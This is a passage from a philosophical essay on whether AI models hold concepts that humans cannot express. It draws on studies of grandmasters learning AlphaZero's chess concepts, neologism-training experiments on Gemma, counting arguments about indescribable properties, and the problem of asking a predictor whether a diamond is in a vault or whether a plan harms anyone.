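In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. A few moves later White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and gets the better position. If Black's pawn hadn't moved, White would be losing. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle chose a more natural bishop move. He or she solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

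The article describes no control group of players who studied ordinary puzzles instead, although the researchers did make that kind of comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero. The grandmasters may therefore have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players this strong look for such moves anyway. They tested only four players and call their results a proof of concept.

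Even so, this is some evidence that people can acquire a machine's concept without having a word for it. Schut and colleagues have trouble putting the concepts into words, and describe one only as something like manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. We can't be certain that the players learned AlphaZero's exact concepts rather than similar ones, but the same is true when a pupil learns from a human coach.

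These concepts may not have been very foreign to begin with. AlphaZero and the grandmasters use the same board, pieces and rules, so the grandmasters could follow every move of its solutions. The filter also favoured concepts that a learner could pick up from a few examples. So the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could never learn.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a possible sign of concepts that no human sentence expresses in a chess network with 270 million parameters. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones, which they say drift towards "alien representations". The lower accuracy doesn't show that the deeper layers contain inexpressible concepts, because they may contain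 the familiar ones in a form that the test missed, or may no longer need them.

### Coining words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters had no names for what they had learned, which would make it awkward to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, want people to coin words for machine concepts, and to teach machines new words for human ones. They consider the objection that we already have all the words we need, and grant that a long description in ordinary language may capture any machine concept. But they think it would be too clumsy to use, as if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. If that's right, machine concepts may be inexpressible only in the sense that we have no single word for them, just as Russian has words for light blue and dark blue but none that covers both.

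Hewitt and colleagues had a language model called Gemma write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained a new word to stand for whatever distinguished the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma's scores for its own answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word works, though not strongly. Rather like "gloobish", it lets someone ask for a quality without knowing what the quality is.

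Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, therefore taught a small Gemma model new words and asked it what they meant. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained only a vector for each new word, using answers that shared a feature, such as being one sentence long or being wrong. Averaged over seven words, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers. The researchers then replaced each word with the model's English description of it. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap, although the model had never seen a description of the words during training.

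The results varied. A word that made the model use "like" very often produced 103% of the difference, while the description produced only 32%.

When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". When they asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would have guessed that "lack" could be a request for brevity. So we can go wrong by taking a model's words to mean what we would mean by them, even when it writes ordinary English. But researchers could discover the difference by trying the word out, much as a traveller learns that a familiar-looking foreign word means something unexpected.

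Most of these features were already human concepts, so the experiment is better evidence that people can teach a model new words than that they can learn its concepts. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model assigned higher probability, a property that is hard to describe in English. Giving the model a few examples of such answers generally did not make it produce more of them, but training a word for them helped.

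### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues make the bolder claim that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their argument is that an idealised network's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some of those properties have no description.

In the earlier example, ten features gave the predictor 1,024 possible states. Any set of these states counts as a property, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. There are fewer than 10²⁸⁷ strings of up to 200 letters and spaces. So almost none of the properties have an English description that short, even if all ten features are as familiar as whether the light is on.

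This doesn't show that the properties are foreign to us. Nearly all of them are arbitrary, like Lewis's collection of a sparrow, a shoe and some coffee. The same count would apply to the cleaner, so anyone who used it to show that machines in particular have inexpressible thoughts would be proving too much. Pierucci and colleagues don't use it this way, and they accept that only experiments can show whether trained networks use any of the properties we can't describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that most of the field studies concepts people readily understand, and that concepts people don't readily understand remain underexplored.

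Pierucci and colleagues also make the more practical point that researchers might be able to locate a state, measure when it is active and find out what happens when they alter it, without being able to say what it represents.

### A face in a line-up

People also have mental contents that they can't fully put into words. A witness may be able to pick a thief out of a line-up even if she can't describe his face well enough to distinguish him from thousands of other men. She may still give a clear answer when a lawyer asks whether he had a beard.

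In the same way, the predictor might reach a conclusion about the vault that no English sentence expresses, but the question "Is the diamond there?" would still have a right answer. To give it, the reporter only has to distinguish the states in which the diamond is there from those in which it isn't, without translating the whole state. One of Nagel's nine-year-olds could likewise ask an engineer whether a bridge was safe and understand the answer without being able to follow the calculations behind it.

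So the objection can succeed against Quine, Putnam and Kripke even if some machine contents can't be expressed in human language. Their arguments don't imply that such contents exist, and refuting those arguments wouldn't rule such contents out. The sceptic may be right that some questions about what the predictor represents have no answer in English, but she would still need evidence that the question about the diamond is one of them.

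Inexpressible contents cause more trouble when the owner asks a broader question, such as whether a plan will harm anyone. Cappelen and Dever discuss Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. If a machine has no concept of harm, we can't give it exactly that rule. They suggest looking for one of the machine's own concepts that depends on facts about how well people's lives go. But, as with the jade, the owner may lack the concepts to ask about the harm a plan would do. Doctors have a similar problem with young children, but they can decide what to tell them partly by remembering what mattered to them at that age. The predictor has no such memories to help a reporter decide what to tell the owner.
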